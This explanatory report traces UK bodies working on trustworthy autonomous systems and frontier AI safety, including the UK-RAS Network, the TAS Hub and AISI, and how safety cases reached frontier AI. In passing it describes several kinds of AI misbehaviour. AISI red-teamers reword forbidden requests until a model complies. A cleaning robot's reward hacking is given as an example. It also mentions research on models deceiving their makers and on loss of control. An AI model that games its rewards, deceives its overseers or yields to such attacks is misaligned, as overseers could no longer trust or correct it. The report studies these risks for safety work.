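Across the fund, Technopolis found no firm evidence of social benefits beyond the use of research in policy and practice. The evaluators say such benefits usually take two or three years to appear after a programme ends. That is reasonable, but it also means nobody can yet say whether the hub made any machine more trustworthy.

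Some of the hub's people and methods passed to Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a research programme with a wider remit that includes AI in organisations and the law. Gopal Ramchurn, who led the hub, is RAi UK's chief executive. In its first year RAi UK held over 20 roundtables and launched 23 research projects, according to its *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024). At least one RAi UK project says it adopted the hub's practice of building responsible research into its core activities. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a paper written with a European association, draws lessons from the TAS programme. The move to RAi UK also took the work further from robots, since most AI in companies and public services is not part of a robot.

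### The AI Security Institute

AISI is the only one of the five whose main job is to examine frontier models. Rishi Sunak's government created it in November 2023 from a temporary taskforce, and it is part of DSIT.

Its researchers test models by asking for information that would help someone make a biological weapon and comparing the answers with what human experts know. They also give a model software tools and measure how far it can break into a simulated company network. Finally, they attack the model's safeguards, for instance by rewording a forbidden request until the model complies, so a model that refuses every dangerous question at first can still fail badly.

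All of this depends on access to the companies' models, which AISI has had through voluntary agreements. This is a weakness because a company could hand over a model too late for the results to matter, or withhold it altogether. Companies benefit from cooperating because they learn about faults before criminals find them. OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. None of the other four bodies has as clear an effect on a frontier AI product.

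Kyle announced the name change in February 2025. The institute would concentrate on security risks, such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research charity, objected to leaving out bias. Kyle had said that AISI's work would not change, and this is mostly right about its testing, which had focused on dangerous abilities from the start. But the objection has some force, because only a month earlier DSIT had broken up the old data ethics unit, which was best placed to cover what AISI's stated remit now left out.

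Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that AISI tests the most powerful models before release, and that concern had grown after OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents during testing. The extra £120 million, about three and a half times the cost of the TAS programme, is for testing new systems, research and developing technical standards. The same package set up a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits are generous, but they leave another public safety body dependent on the companies whose technology worries the government.

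### Shared people, universities and funders

The network, the Turing and the TAS Hub share a funder, EPSRC. EPSRC is a founding member of the Turing and awarded it £100 million in core funding for 2024 to 2029. EPSRC also delivered the TAS programme for UKRI. The fund that paid for TAS spent another £38.8 million on an AI and data science programme that the Turing delivered.

Many of the same universities are involved in both the network and these other bodies. The University of Edinburgh was a founding member of the network, alongside Imperial, Heriot-Watt and the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and one of the Turing's five founding universities. Heriot-Watt University's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* lists TAS researchers at Imperial, Heriot-Watt and Manchester, which now leads the network. Southampton took part in the network from its launch and later led the TAS Hub. Nick Jennings, who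 spoke for the University of Southampton at that launch, later chaired the 2023 review of the Turing.

These overlaps make it hard to say who influenced whom. The network claims to have helped bring about the TAS programme, but UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* traces it to EPSRC's own Big Ideas initiative. The University of York says the influence of its assurance research is "particularly apparent" in TAS. All three accounts could be true, because the same professor might have belonged to the network, advised EPSRC and worked with York in the same year.

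The network's links with the two government bodies are harder to find. The Centre and AISI answered to ministers, did not depend on EPSRC grants, and did not need a robotics laboratory for their main work.

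## Whether its idea of safety reached the frontier AI debate, and why it stayed in robotics

### Two white papers on AI

The network's members were aware of loss of control several years before the government set up AISI. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a white paper written for the network in 2017 (Andreu Perez, Deligianni et al., 2018), relays 18 topics from Stanford University's long-running study of AI's effects on society. Under loss of control, it describes the possibility of AI becoming independent of people as "a major concern" and recommends research on both the technology and how to govern it. "Safety and autonomy" is a separate topic, covering verification and validation, which are routine work for safety engineers. Guang-Zhong Yang, the network's chair, wrote the paper with three others, so it is probably close to the leadership's view.

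The roboticists also reported that funding for AI safety, ethics and policy had almost doubled in three years. Groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute, together with technology companies, had put in $6.6 million in 2016. The source for the trend was an article on the website of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity whose supporters were early to worry about AI. The roboticists were therefore reading at least some of the same material as people who worried about AI escaping control.

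Andreu Perez and colleagues nevertheless treated human-like AI as remote. They defined "true" AI as able to think, feel emotions and have goals of its own, and saw "no evidence yet" that it could exist before 2050, which is a weaker claim than a forecast that it won't. The definition is a bigger problem. A system can be hard to stop without feeling anything, so the absence of human-like AI was never much reassurance about loss of control.

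The paper ends with five recommendations. Two are for sustained investment in robotics and AI research, and the others deal with public engagement, workers' skills, and legal and ethical questions. None mentions loss of control, although the paper earlier calls for studies of it. The request for work on "mitigating adverse effects" could be read to include it, but an official who read only the recommendations would not have learned of the concern.

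The second paper, the UK-RAS Network's *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, came out in 2019. Its five authors included John McDermid, a safety engineer at York, and Alan Winfield, who had drafted the ethics paper for the network's 2016 evidence to MPs. They set aside artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, and assumed that any AI in a robot serves a "narrow" purpose such as planning a route. That was reasonable for the robots of 2019, but it left out the kind of system that frontier developers were trying to build.

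On the last page of the main text, though, they pointed out that AI researchers and safety engineers use the term "AI safety" quite differently. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers mostly at AI companies, and thought its problems were relevant to robots because those problems show how a learning system can produce results nobody wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might learn to point its camera at the ceiling. They concluded that the robotics, AI and safety engineering communities "need to work together". The discussion takes up one paragraph and is the clearest link to AI safety research in either paper.

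### Gaps in assurance

The discussion of assurance in the UK-RAS Network ethics paper is more useful for frontier AI than its discussion of AI safety. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that funds safety research, had reviewed robotics and found "white spaces", aspects of robots' behaviour that nobody could adequately assess. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme at York grew out of that review, and its researchers looked for the gaps that would do the most damage if they remained. Without adequate ways to assess robots, permissive regulators might allow unsafe machines, while strict ones might block safe machines that would have helped people.

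Verifying neural networks is one of these gaps. An engineer can check a conventional braking program by tracing each rule back to a requirement. A neural network that recognises pedestrians uses a very large set of numbers adjusted in training instead of such rules. The engineer can test it on thousands of pictures, but a good score doesn't show why the network succeeded or whether it will recognise somebody carrying a wardrobe.

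Handover to a human is another. Winfield, McDermid and their co-authors applied the principle that "ought implies can", which means that people have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. If a shipping company moves its captains to a control room on land, each captain will probably have to watch several ships for the change to pay. The company can't fairly hold a captain responsible for a collision if nobody could have followed all the ships at once. Winfield and his co-authors saw the same problem in the Boeing 737 Max crash in Indonesia. The pilots repeatedly overrode an automated flight control system and still lost the aircraft, although a different crew had coped on the same plane a day earlier.

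The paper also asks whether a regulator may allow a system into use while knowing that no adequate method exists for assuring it. The question concerns robots that would help elderly people go on living at home, where refusing approval would deny them that help. The paper does not answer it, and governments face much the same question about frontier models.

### Traces in frontier AI documents

The network is hard to find in the literature on frontier AI. In a 2024 description of its research on safety cases, AISI listed Apollo Research, Redwood Research, the Centre for the Governance of AI and two unnamed AI companies as partners. It was also talking to researchers in system safety. AISI did not mention the network, though one or more of those researchers could have been members.

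The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has closer personal links to the network. Its 2025 edition lists McDermid as a contributor, along with Gopal Ramchurn, who led the TAS Hub, and Nick Jennings, who spoke at the network's launch. It is unclear whether any edition cites the network's papers. But even with McDermid involved, Bengio's team defined safety cases using two 2024 papers on frontier AI, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI safety summit in November 2023, has no bibliography, so it is little help in tracing academic influence.

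The network's absence from York's own work is more surprising. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) extends York's methods to frontier models; BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". McDermid co-wrote it, and much of it concerns ethics. Its 168 references include publications by AISI and by David Leslie of the Turing Institute, but none of the network's white papers, not even the one on ethics that McDermid co-wrote. Its acknowledged funders are the Lloyd's Register Foundation and a doctoral centre that UKRI supports. Apart from McDermid, the one small link to the network is Ana MacIntosh, who reviewed the network's ethics paper in 2019 and also commented on the BIG Argument.

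### How safety cases reached frontier AI

Safety cases are much older than the network. Habli and colleagues trace them to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. A regulator sets the safety goal, and the operator, who knows the plant better, has to argue that the plant meets it.

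York's main contribution was a way of setting out the argument. Tim Kelly and McDermid published reusable patterns for safety cases in 1997, 18 years before the network began. Kelly also developed Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram that starts with a claim such as "this aircraft is acceptably safe", splits it into smaller claims, and ends each branch in evidence. By 2014, three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation, according to Feakins and colleagues.

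Safety cases have a mixed record. The review that followed the loss of an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 showed how a safety case can become a paper exercise. Habli and colleagues admit that industries have adopted safety cases because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. Their long use in other industries therefore does not establish that they would work for frontier AI.

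The method reached frontier AI in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) based its account of a safety case's scope, objectives, arguments and evidence on Kelly's work. One possible objective it gave was a limit on the yearly probability that a model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Later that year, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketched an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with serious cyber attacks. It cited a set of safety case templates for autonomous systems that Philippa Ryan, a co-author of the BIG Argument, helped write.

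The easiest argument to make is that a model is unable to cause harm, but it fails once the model becomes capable enough. Buhl and colleagues list three alternatives, taken from earlier work by Joshua Clymer and others. A developer can argue that controls would stop the model from causing harm, that the model reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have checked it. There were not yet well-established methods for supporting any of these arguments. AISI began sketching them before anyone could complete them, so that researchers would know which experiments were missing.

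Habli and colleagues redrew Clymer's arguments in York's notation and made them the general-purpose branch of a larger safety case. Other branches cover ethics, the whole system in which a model operates, and models trained for a single purpose. For a hospital assistant built on a language model, the general-purpose branch might address whether the model would help somebody make a weapon, while the system branch would address whether a wrong dose could reach a patient. By this stage York and frontier AI safety researchers were drawing on each other's work, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites York's papers alongside AISI's.

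York's researchers are unhappy with how frontier AI developers have used their method, the safety case. Feakins and colleagues argue that a plane is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not simply because it didn't crash in tests. They say that frontier safety cases are mostly arguments, made just before release, that testers found nothing unacceptable. This criticism is fair to much of the work but less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who want developers to start a safety case during design and keep updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that discussion but consider it brief.

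The network played at most a small part in this. It published McDermid's work on ethics and made roboticists aware of the assurance programme. But York already had the method, the Lloyd's Register Foundation provided money, and frontier AI researchers could find Kelly's work themselves. A conversation at a network event may have helped someone, but the method would very likely have reached frontier AI without the network.

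### Why the network stayed in robotics

The simplest explanation for why the network stayed in robotics is that its grant was for coordinating robotics research. Safety was not one of the aims of UK-RAS+, even though that grant started almost a year after ChatGPT appeared. The applicants may have settled their plans earlier. The funders had no general objection to the subject, since UKRI supports the doctoral centre at York where Feakins and colleagues studied how to argue that a model is not deceiving its makers. The network had also published a paper in 2017 on finance, brain simulation and quantum computing. So the grant set the network's priorities, but it is unlikely to have prevented a paper on frontier AI.

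The network's early authors saw no evidence of human-like AI before 2050, so they had little reason to include loss of control in their recommendations. This explains the early papers fairly well, but it works less well after 2022. McDermid, for one, set general AI aside in 2019 but was writing about frontier models by the end of 2024. He did that work through York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, and the network did not change its subject with him.

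Lack of access to frontier models is a weak explanation for why the network's idea of safety stayed in robotics. Without access, the network could not run the kind of tests AISI runs, but its academics could still have written about assurance using published results. Habli and colleagues did this with results from the British and American institutes' joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which testers got past the model's safeguards.

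Many other organisations were already working on AI ethics. In the UK-RAS Network ethics paper, Winfield, McDermid and their co-authors complained that new material appeared so quickly that it was hard to add anything useful. Their annex lists 25 sets of principles, from Asimov's laws of robotics to Google's, and 13 organisations or initiatives, including the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. This was a good reason not to publish another set of principles, but it doesn't explain why the network neglected loss of control. No British government body was testing frontier models for that in 2019, four years before AISI was founded.

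There is also a respectable argument for dividing the work. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use "downstream" for the safety of a product in its setting and "upstream" for the safety of a general model before anyone knows how people will use it. They point out that the same humanoid robot needs different precautions in different settings. In a care home, it must limit its force when it touches frail people who may move suddenly. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, who must be able to switch off its autonomy before approaching.

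Regulators divide their work in a similar way. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency can judge an AI system that plans ships' voyages, but it has neither the powers nor the staff to assess risks outside shipping. McDermid and colleagues would leave those wider risks, such as one fault disrupting the booking systems for every kind of transport at once, to national AI regulators. On this view, a robotics network is right to limit itself to robots.

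But they also want the two groups to share their findings, much as the network's ethics paper urged in 2019. The division of labour helps to defend the network's niche, but there is no sign that the network weighed these arguments before choosing it. The network probably stayed in robotics mainly because of its grant and the habits of a group formed to promote the field.

### Robots that run on general-purpose models

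The division is easiest to defend when robots and general-purpose models are separate products, but researchers are now combining them. *Which AI for robotics?* (Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that take spoken instructions through a language model, or use one to guess where things are in an unfamiliar building. A newer type of model, the vision-language-action model, also controls the robot's movement. Researchers start with a model trained on pictures and text, write a robot's movements as text tokens, and train the model further on recordings of robots at work. The model can then produce the next movement much as a chatbot produces the next word.

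This means the upstream problem also affects the robot. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) report in *What's Your Context* that companies already use general-purpose AI in safety-critical settings, including clinical assistants and software that explains a self-driving car's decisions as it makes them. They argue that these models can be more complex than established, context-specific assurance methods were built to handle.

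Some of the older methods may extend to AI. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers ask what would happen if each flow in a system were missing, unwanted, too strong or of the wrong kind. They could ask the same about a language model's instructions to a robot arm. McDermid and colleagues suggest adding failures that AI researchers have identified, such as distributional shift, in which conditions differ from those in training (a driving model trained on American roads may be unsafe on British ones, for instance). They admit that nobody has yet worked out how to add such failures systematically, and that doing it by hand would be far too slow.

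Backup systems also need rethinking. Engineers often protect against a failure by adding a second component, which helps only if the two don't fail together. A company might use one AI model to check another's plans, but if both were trained on the same data, they could miss the same hazard. McDermid and colleagues make this objection to safety cases that rely on such checks. A robot can instead have a simple mechanical limit on the force of its arm, which works whatever the model outputs, though it won't stop the robot from giving a patient the wrong medicine.

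The two fields also have very different standards. Safety engineers may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, whereas in some evaluations tens of per cent of attempts to get round a model's safeguards have succeeded. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is for failures in ordinary use and the second for deliberate attacks. But both risks would apply to a hospital robot that takes spoken orders from anyone in the corridor.

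It is uncertain how soon this will matter on a large scale. Billard and colleagues point out that the internet has no store of robot movements comparable to its text and pictures, and that skills learned in simulation often work less well on real machines. They favour combining learning with conventional control methods whose behaviour engineers can prove. That work suits the network's members and leaves AISI's work on models in data centres largely unchanged. But a proper test of a robot run by a frontier model would need both a robotics laboratory, which the members have, and early access to the model, which AISI gets by agreement with the companies.
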